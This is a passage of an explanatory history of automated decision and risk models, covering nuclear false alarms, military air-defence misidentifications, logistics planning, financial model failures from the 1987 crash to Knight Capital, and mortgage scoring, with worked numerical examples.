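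The real system raised alarms more often than once in 1,000 days. Between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences. They held another 147, roughly one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went as far as a threat assessment conference. The causes were the test scenario, the chip, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch whose path looked unusual. With four false alarms in 18 months and the same assumed chance of attack, about one in 700 alarms at that level would be real.

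But nobody knows the true chance of a nuclear attack on a given day, and the last row shows how much the result depends on it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same false alerts could have been more dangerous at a time of serious tension, because officers would have been jumpier. Their reaction would have been partly justified, since an alarm is more likely to be true in a crisis. Even so, a 1% chance of attack may justify starting engines but could not justify firing missiles.

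### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command there, and his job was to validate warnings from a satellite system that had entered service that year. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

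Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could line up, and high clouds over the base would then reflect sunlight towards the satellite. Each sunlit cloud would have looked like the exhaust of another missile.

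Petrov reported a malfunction. He believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive strike, so a count of five missiles was evidence against the alarm, much as the random numbers had been at SAC. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) he said that the alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly that he grew suspicious. Colleagues who watched for missiles by other means had detected none. If they relied on ground radar, this was weak evidence at that point, because the radars could detect missiles only in about the last 15 minutes of flight.

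Under the rules, Petrov had to base the decision on the computer's readings, so he had to go against the rules to be right. He later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50, which is far above the 1% in the worked example but matches the table's row for a crisis.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates Petrov's role by crediting him alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. Podvig found that early warning had a fairly limited role in Soviet nuclear operations, and that the system was required to detect a mass attack but never isolated launches. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's bunker and any decision. Soviet plans also called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Petrov knew none of this for certain, and nobody can say what his superiors would have done if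 he had confirmed the alarm.

Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat for equipment that its makers had rushed into service. He received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one would always be free of reflections.

### RYaN

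Soviet leaders also had a computer model to help them judge how likely an attack was. It dated from 1979 and drew on military, political and economic indicators, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear strike, according to a study by the CIA (1997). The collection programme was called RYaN or VRYaN, from the Russian for a sudden nuclear missile attack.

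In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reviewed the episode for the White House. It found that a special KGB unit ran the model to measure the "correlation of forces", the balance of power between the two sides. The model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. The board believed that Soviet leaders relied heavily on it during the war scare. The model had more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to passages quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped it decide when to launch a nuclear war*.

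The KGB's model looked like a scoring model but lacked the past cases that make one trustworthy. Dawes wanted 15 or 20 past cases for each predictor before he would rely on fitted weights. The KGB had 40,000 elements and no past nuclear first strikes, so its weights could only be opinions. The inference from "we are weaker" to "they may attack" was also an opinion, and no amount of data about the balance of power could test it.

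The input was also suspect. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 of 292 indicators that might precede an attack. Officers abroad had orders to look for such signs, and the defector Oleg Gordievsky later said that they sent alarming reports they did not believe themselves. Moscow could then take the volume of reports as confirmation. In the earlier calculation, a score based on such reports could move a leader from the first row of the table to the last even if American behaviour had not changed.

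The reviewers concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive obtained the review in 2015, after a 12-year fight. The CIA study also concluded that the Soviet fears were largely genuine, though observers had dismissed them as propaganda. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The review is good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but much weaker evidence that any of their decisions depended on the model's output.

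### USS Vincennes

A false missile warning had to pass through several command posts before anyone could launch a weapon in response, but a warship's crew can identify and destroy an aircraft within a few minutes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, identification and weapons control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation and compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. Aegis had correctly tracked the Airbus, which was climbing after take-off from Bandar Abbas, within a commercial air corridor. The aircraft's transponder was sending a civilian code.

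The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed. One operator had left his equipment reading signals from the airfield at Bandar Abbas after the airliner moved away from it, so he saw a military transponder code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. The F-14 report spread through the control room, and several men then recalled a descent that does not appear in the recordings. Fogarty thought that stress might have played a major part, as might the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected.

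This was nearly the reverse of automation bias, since accepting the computer's data would have saved the airliner. But the design of the displays contributed to the mistake. The large screens did not show altitude, so a crew member who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. The correct data was in the system, but it was of little use to a captain who had a few minutes to decide during a gun battle.

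The rules allowed the captain, Will Rogers, to fire first at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. They reflected the experience of USS Stark, which had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft the year before and lost 37 sailors. Rogers ordered radio warnings, which the airliner did not answer, and got a superior's agreement before firing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he was given, and the Navy did not punish him. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

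### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot air defence system automated more than Aegis had on the Vincennes, because its software could run the engagement as well as suggest what a target was. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it.

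In the Tornado's case, the computer classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. They covered weapons from all over the world, but could have been much tighter if based on the weapons Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's transponder had probably failed, so it did not identify the aircraft as friendly.

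The crew believed the missile was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide, and their battery lacked the communications equipment that would have shown them a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and taught them too little about recognising false alarms. The rules let them fire in self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. Automation bias may partly explain the crew's decision, but it's unclear what they could have checked the computer against.

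In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, an arrangement designed for heavy missile attacks. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight of those engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success.

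But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile attack. Software that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Designers had built Patriot for a war in which most of the objects it detected would be hostile, but almost everything it detected in this one was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would help only if they also had better identification data and some time to use it.

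### USS Gettysburg

Identification failed again on the night of 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with the names and any punishments blacked out.

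The crew of the Vincennes had erred despite accurate sensor data, but the Gettysburg's crew had poor data to begin with. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which asks an aircraft's transponder for a coded reply, had been failing on and off for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead was having problems too. The system labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly".

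The label "unknown" was accurate, but people on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. They also wrongly believed that Link 16 and IFF were working, according to Air Force Times's report on the investigation. The lack of a friendly reply is almost no reason to suspect an aircraft unless IFF is working. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night, and the crew mistook the jets for missiles.

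Crew members skipped some of the procedural checks that could have stopped the engagement. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer supervising the strike group's operations did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence, yet it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.

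The investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but said action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had relieved Captain Justin Hodges of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged a failure to assess the combined risk from worn equipment and inexperienced crews. The IFF fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting it and other faults in Aegis software. The aircrew's frustration at the apparent lack of accountability had already led to their accounts of the incident appearing on social media.

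### DART

One military program from this period did what its sponsors hoped, and its task was very different. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move an army to Saudi Arabia. Planners needed to match each unit and its equipment with a ship or aircraft, a port and an arrival date. Changing one movement could upset hundreds of others, and reworking a large plan by the older methods took weeks.

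DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which reduced this to hours. A plan could involve 50,000 vehicles, items of cargo and people. Planners edited it on screen, simulated the transport network to see where it would break down, and tried again. DART was fully a decision support tool, because the planners chose what to change and had time to examine the result.

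The task suited a machine for much the same reasons that configuring orders had suited XCON. A ship's hold has a known capacity and a voyage takes a roughly predictable time, so the program could check a plan against objective facts. Its users did not have to pick out one real event among a thousand false ones. The simulation would usually expose an impossible schedule, and if it did not, staff at the port would find out within days and the planners could correct it. Iraq could have interfered with the shipping, but it had no way to make the software underestimate the size of a division.

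DARPA's leaders later said that DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI research in 30 years. That is a sponsor's estimate, and it depends on the value placed on planners' time and on troops arriving sooner. Producing a plan in hours does not by itself prove that the army arrived earlier, because ships still had to load and sail. The speed mattered most when the plan changed, as it did greatly in the autumn of 1990, when Washington decided to send an additional armoured corps from Germany.

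## Trading and risk models, from the 1987 crash to Knight Capital in 2012

When a fund trades on a financial model's advice, it moves the prices that the model takes as input, whereas DART's planners could rework a schedule without changing the size of a ship's hold. The effect is negligible for one small fund, but in October 1987 a handful of large institutions traded this way at the same time, and the Dow Jones index of American shares lost 22.6% in a day.

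### Portfolio insurance

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date. A pension fund that owns shares and a put on them limits its losses, but it has to pay for the put. With portfolio insurance, the fund imitated the put instead of buying it. A computer model calculated how the fund should divide its money between shares and cash at each level of the market, so that it would end up with about what the shares and the put would have been worth.

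Suppose that an index stands at 100 and moves up or down by 10 points in each of three periods, and that cash earns no interest. A fund with $102.5 million could buy the index for $100 million and spend $2.5 million on a put that guarantees it at least $90 million at the end. Instead it starts with $75 million in shares and follows the model as the index falls.

| Index | Fund's value | Trade | Shares afterwards | Cash afterwards |
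|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $102.5m | Starting position | $75m | $27.5m |
| 90 | $95m | Sells $22.5m of shares | $45m | $50m |
| 80 | $90m | Sells the remaining $40m | None | $90m |

After the second fall the fund holds exactly $90 million in cash, so a third fall can't reduce its value. If the index had recovered from 90 to 100 instead, the fund would have been worth $100 million and, following the model, would have put all its cash back into shares. It would have lost $2.5 million, the same amount the put would have cost, because it held fewer shares on the way up than on the way down.

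The arithmetic works only if the fund can sell at 90 and again at 80. If the index dropped from 90 to 70 before the fund could trade, the fund would be left with $85 million, less than its floor.

In practice most insured funds kept their shares and sold index futures, which are contracts to trade the index later at a price agreed now, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. When futures became cheaper than the underlying shares, other firms, called index arbitrageurs, bought the futures and sold the shares, so selling in the futures market soon spread to the stock market.

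### When many funds follow the rule

The rule was sound for one fund in a large market. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, found that a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall. That is about 2% for each 1%. The sales themselves lower the index, and the model then calls for more. If g is the further fall that each 1% fall causes, then:

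g = 0.02 × insured assets (in $ billions) × percentage fall per $1 billion sold

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − g)

The table applies this to bad news that would lower the index by 5% if no fund had insurance. The price effects are invented.

| Insured assets | Total fall if each $1bn sold lowers the index by 0.25% | Total fall if it lowers the index by 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $15bn | 5.4% | 5.9% |
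| $60bn | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| $90bn | 9.1% | 50% |

The commission estimated $60 billion to $90 billion for October 1987, after more than fourfold growth during the year. A fund that tested its model on earlier years would have tested it under conditions similar to those in the top row. The last cell shows how abruptly the result worsens as g approaches 1, though its 50% is not a realistic forecast because people would stop obeying the model first.

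### October 1987

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after a poor trade figure and a bill to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client that had followed its adviser exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out roughly how much the insurers still had to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price.

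On Monday the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sold 13 batches of almost $100 million each before it stopped at about 2 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange's automated order system fell behind, many arbitrageurs stopped using it, and futures and share prices diverged. Futures ended the day down 29%.

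Even this was a small fraction of the $20 billion to $30 billion in sales that the Brady Commission estimated the formulas required over the whole episode. The commission blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each portfolio insurer had counted on finding buyers quickly, but they all needed them at once.

The cascade theory holds that the insurers' selling fed on itself and turned a moderate decline into a crash. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) called this perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates American futures markets, disagreed. It thought a cascade could describe at most a brief technical adjustment, which resulted from the general fall in prices and did not cause it.

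Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, had a simpler objection. They doubted that the insurers' sales on 19 October, which came to 0.2% of the value of American shares, could have lowered the market by 20%. They had a product to defend, but their doubt was consistent with the research of the time, which suggested that selling 1% of a company's shares lowered the price by 1% at most.

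Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that this research doesn't carry over to the whole market. They estimate that trading in index futures runs about 225 times faster than trading in a less liquid individual share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in the futures is therefore like selling 5% of a share's daily volume every day for 225 days. Their formula, fitted to about 400,000 orders for individual shares from 2001 to 2005, gives a fall of about 17% for the 1987 crash. The conventional assumption gives 0.6%, and the actual fall over the episode was 32%.

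The same formula gives 46% for the crash of 1929, when the market fell 25%, so the 17% could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Kyle had also served on the Brady Commission's staff. Still, the 17% estimate is the best available answer to Leland and Rubinstein, and it suggests that the rule caused roughly half the fall. The commission's evidence accounts for some of the rest: mutual funds selling to repay their customers, traders selling ahead of the insurers, and overloaded exchange systems. Nobody has found news from that weekend that would justify a one-fifth fall in the market. But the rule can't directly explain why share prices also fell steeply abroad, where few funds used portfolio insurance.

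### The Gaussian copula

Portfolio insurance became dangerous because so many funds used it, whereas the Gaussian copula, as rating agencies applied it to mortgage securities, would have misled an investor even if no one else had used it.

Banks pool thousands of mortgages and sell the right to the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the others have lost everything. The senior tranche's safety depends on whether borrowers default separately or together. In 2000 David Li, who worked in credit research at the RiskMetrics Group, published a convenient way to calculate the chance of loans defaulting together, for any set of loans. By the middle of the decade the main rating agencies used versions of it to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged tranches from many mortgage pools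 into new tranches.

In the simplest version, each borrower has a score X:

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M represents conditions that all borrowers share, such as national house prices, and Z represents conditions specific to each borrower. Both follow the normal, or Gaussian, bell curve. A borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the expected default rate. The correlation ρ determines how strongly X depends on M. When ρ is 0, defaults are unrelated, and the default rate in a large pool hardly varies. When it is 1, either everyone defaults or no one does.

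If 5% of borrowers in a very large pool default on average, each default loses half the loan, and the senior tranche is protected against losses of up to 10% of the pool, then the tranche loses money only when more than 20% of borrowers default. Under the bell curve, M is −2 or lower about one time in 44. When M is −2 and the correlation is 0.05, 11% of borrowers default and the senior tranche is untouched. At a correlation of 0.20, 20% default, which uses up the tranche's protection.

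| Assumed correlation | Chance of a senior loss if 5% default on average | Chance of a senior loss if 10% default on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 14.6% |

Higher correlation shifts risk towards the senior tranche without changing the pool's average loss, which is the same all the way down each column. An analyst could therefore forecast the default rate perfectly and still call a risky tranche safe. Someone who assumed a 5% default rate and a correlation of 0.05, when the true values were 10% and 0.20, would have understated the tranche's risk by a factor of about a thousand.

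That mistake was easy to make because the agencies' detailed records on risky mortgages came mostly from years of rising house prices. While prices rose, a borrower who lost a job could sell the house or refinance the loan, so the defaults that occurred came from personal misfortunes and looked largely unrelated. In the formula, M had hardly moved, so nobody could use those records to measure how strongly borrowers respond to a shared shock. When prices fell across the country, borrowers lost these options at the same time. Default rates and correlations rose together, which is a move down and to the right in the table. CDOs suffered most, because the tranches inside them tended to fail in the same conditions.

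Moody's estimated some of the correlations without data. Gary Witt, a manager there, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency had no good model for the correlations between mortgage securities and "made them up" by asking its analysts how related they thought the securities were. The commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

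The formula was only one of the causes. Lenders had lowered their standards, some loan documents were false, and the rating agencies earned their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle American government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Traders also had good reason to distrust the model, because to reproduce market prices they had to enter a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool, although a pool can have only one.

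### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the American share market fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is the official account, which staff at the CFTC wrote jointly with staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of the share market. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

Prices had already been falling because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It had once spread a sale of this size over more than five hours, using traders as well as programs that considered price and time. This time it used one program, set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless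 of price or time.

The instruction works when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, as it usually does. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. At 9% of volume, 27,000 extra contracts would let the program sell roughly 2,400 more, even though these traders had kept only about 200. The program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

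At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then stabilised. The shares of individual companies had not yet reached their lowest prices. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically after the sudden fall, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, describes SEC interviews in which these firms said they hadn't known whether the prices were real or a data fault, and many had thought it safer to stop. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point, but there were too few buyers, and the loss reached 36% before the price recovered. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

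CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge that made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the program was running. The "less than 9%" figure is a poor defence because the program was set to sell 9% of volume, so it could not have taken a much larger share however much harm it did. A better measure is how much more long-term sellers sold than long-term buyers bought, which was about 30,000 contracts up to 2:45. The program alone had sold 35,000 by then.

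In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade over four days and found that high-frequency traders responded to prices during the crash much as they had on the days before. Together with slower market makers, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. But the formula Kyle and Obizhaeva applied to 1987 gives a fall of only 0.6% for this sale, which suggests that its speed and the scarcity of buyers mattered far more than its size. The official account also does not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader near London who pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large E-mini orders he intended to cancel, including some on the day of the crash.

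### The London Whale

Traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies default. Their positions were so large that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale.

The bank limited such positions partly by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated proportion of days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20, but VaR does not indicate how much more. It is also a poor guide to a position that would take months to sell, because the bank's own selling would push the price down, as the portfolio insurers' selling had.

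In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its limit. Later that month the bank introduced a new VaR model, and the figure dropped overnight from $132 million to $66 million, though the traders had not reduced the position. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that JPMorgan's own investigation later found an error in one of them. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result is 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or 4.8%. Dividing by the sum halves every movement, so the market looked half as volatile as it was.

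The error probably wasn't decisive, though its simplicity made it famous. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), quoted in Common Dreams (2013), found that managers largely ignored breaches of the risk limits or ended them by raising the limit. Traders and risk staff frequently attacked risk measures as too pessimistic and proposed changes that would lower them. When another model put the possible loss at $6.3 billion, a senior risk manager called the figure "garbage", according to Insider Monkey's summary of the Senate findings, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. People who wanted a lower number had little reason to check a model that gave them one, even though American supervisors had issued guidance on testing models the year before.

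On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion and told investors that its disclosure controls were effective, according to the SEC's later order. By then it had dropped the new model. Its chief financial officer argued that the bank therefore had not had to disclose the January change, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. In 2013 JPMorgan paid American and British regulators about $920 million.

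### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to a single server.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders ("parents") into small ones ("children") and sent the children to exchanges. All eight of the router's servers still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked how much of the parent had been filled and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

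In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail customers. The code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight didn't require anyone else to check. The flag now activated the retail program on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The invented rules for the card issuer went wrong in a similar way, when a second rule redefined the word "unusual" while an old rule still used it.

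When the market opened, the eighth server received its share of the flagged orders and began sending child orders continuously. It turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

Before trading began that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, the engineers guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight also had a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders.

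The firm needed a $400 million rescue within days and later merged with a rival. The SEC fined it $12 million.

### Why ordinary tests missed these failures

The copula's correlations were wrong, so the ratings were wrong for every investor who relied on them. A portfolio insurance model could be right for each client and still fail when other firms' clients received the same advice. Knight's new trading code was apparently fine, but the failure occurred because the firm installed it on only seven of its eight servers.

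Mortgage ratings, portfolio insurance and Knight's trading software each needed a different check. Testing a mortgage model on past cases would have confirmed the agencies' mistake, because those cases came from the boom. The agencies needed to ask what would happen if house prices fell nationally, whether or not their records contained an example. Portfolio insurance clients needed to know how much money other funds had committed to the same rule, which they couldn't learn by studying their own portfolios. Testing Knight's new code would not have found the fault, which was on a server that didn't have that code. A second person comparing the eight servers would have found it in minutes.

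The other two cases are less clear-cut. On 6 May the mutual fund's program followed its instructions, but they were unsuitable for a market with so few buyers. At JPMorgan the formula was wrong, and the people who should have caught the error had the wrong incentives.

### Trading halts

A trading halt gives buyers time to appear when many programs are selling at once, though the evidence on halts is mixed even for sudden crashes. A halt would not have helped the holders of mortgage securities, who lost money over months on assets that rarely traded.

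The day after the 1987 crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., which stopped most portfolio insurers from selling. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt interrupted the selling but did not reduce the amount the models still required. Companies' announcements of share buybacks seem to have done more to end the fall.

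The Brady Commission recommended coordinated trading halts, known as circuit breakers, and exchanges adopted them in 1988. They first halted the whole market on 27 October 1997, after a fall of about 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 25 minutes prices had fallen far enough to close the market for the day. Regulators then raised the thresholds so much that the 2010 flash crash did not reach them.

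The five-second pause in the E-mini has the best record of any halt described here. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and that the exchange then restarted trading with an auction. This let new buyers arrive before the next sale. But this is only one case, and the price may have been close to its low anyway.

In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for any large company whose shares moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). About a dozen companies' shares triggered them in the first few months. Berman considered the trial a success but preferred a system of moving price bands, which would prevent trades at absurd prices and give a share a chance to recover without a halt. Exchanges introduced the bands in 2013. On 24 August 2015, during another steep fall at the opening, they caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and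 funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they couldn't trade it or some of the shares inside it. The bands prevented trades at a penny, but they made it harder for arbitrageurs to correct less extreme pricing errors.

Market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, each for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. The market never reached the next threshold, 13%, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts. China fared much worse in January 2016 with a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. On the rule's fourth day in force, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators abandoned the rule that evening. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, much as traders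 in 1987 sold ahead of the insurers. The Chinese thresholds were so close together that after the first halt, investors could expect the second to follow soon.

### Limits on orders

A limit that blocks an order before it reaches the exchange is better suited to a fault like Knight's. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a preset amount of capital or appear to be mistakes. The rule was already in force when Knight's server went wrong, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it. The case shows that a firm can fail to install the safeguard, just as it can fail to install the software, but it provides little evidence of how well a working limit performs.

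On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed a number into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that began selling it in portions. European share indices dropped, and the program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. A sensible limit would have blocked the remaining $189 billion too, since it was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

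The trader had also seen a pop-up listing hundreds of warnings, but only the first few lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss the whole list without scrolling through it. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

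## Lending decisions by score, 1995 to 2026

A mortgage lender may wait years to learn whether it was right to approve a loan. Even so, American lenders handed much of this judgement to scoring models in under a decade. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, introduced its Loan Prospector system in 1995, and its rival Fannie Mae soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002 about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through one of these systems or a lender's own system, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

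### From a probability to a decision

Before a model's estimate of the chance of default can settle anything, somebody has to decide what a good loan is worth and what a bad one costs. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $600. If p is the chance of default, then:

expected profit = 100 × (1 − p) − 600 × p = 100 − 700p

The expected profit is zero when p is 100/700, or about 14.3%. The lender should approve applicants whose p is below that figure and refuse those above it. In general, the cut-off is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If a default cost $1,900, the cut-off would be 5%, the figure the card issuer chose in the earlier example.

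The table applies the 14.3% cut-off to 1,000 invented applicants. The last column shows what happens if every group defaults twice as often as the model predicted.

| Estimated chance of default | Applicants | Expected profit per loan | Expected profit from the group | Profit if defaults double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | $86 | $34,400 | $28,800 |
| 8% | 300 | $44 | $13,200 | −$3,600 |
| 13% | 200 | $9 | $1,800 | −$16,400 |
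| 20% | 100 | −$40 | −$4,000 | −$18,000 |

A lender that approves the first three groups expects to make $49,400, and 6.4% of its borrowers default. Approving everyone would add the fourth group's 100 loans, which would lose $4,000, even though the average default rate would rise only to 7.8%, still far below the cut-off. The lender therefore has to apply the cut-off to each applicant, because a manager who looks only at the average might approve the fourth group.

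The lender would give up only $1,800 by refusing all 200 people in the 13% group, so it has almost no financial reason to care whether they are approved. The decision matters much more to the applicants, 174 of whom would have repaid.

The cut-off also depends on who bears the loss. If the lender can sell the loan and pass on most of the risk, so that a default costs it only $50, its cut-off rises to 67%. The model's estimate for each applicant stays the same, and even a perfectly accurate model would not prevent the resulting bad loans.

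Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* (2006) reports that, to meet its affordable housing goals, Freddie Mac changed the approval cutoff in Loan Prospector that year and accepted thousands of borderline borrowers, favouring certain areas and income levels. In the formula, this added a penalty for refusing these borrowers. The change may have been a sensible policy, but it did not make the borrowers more likely to repay.

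### Automated mortgage underwriting

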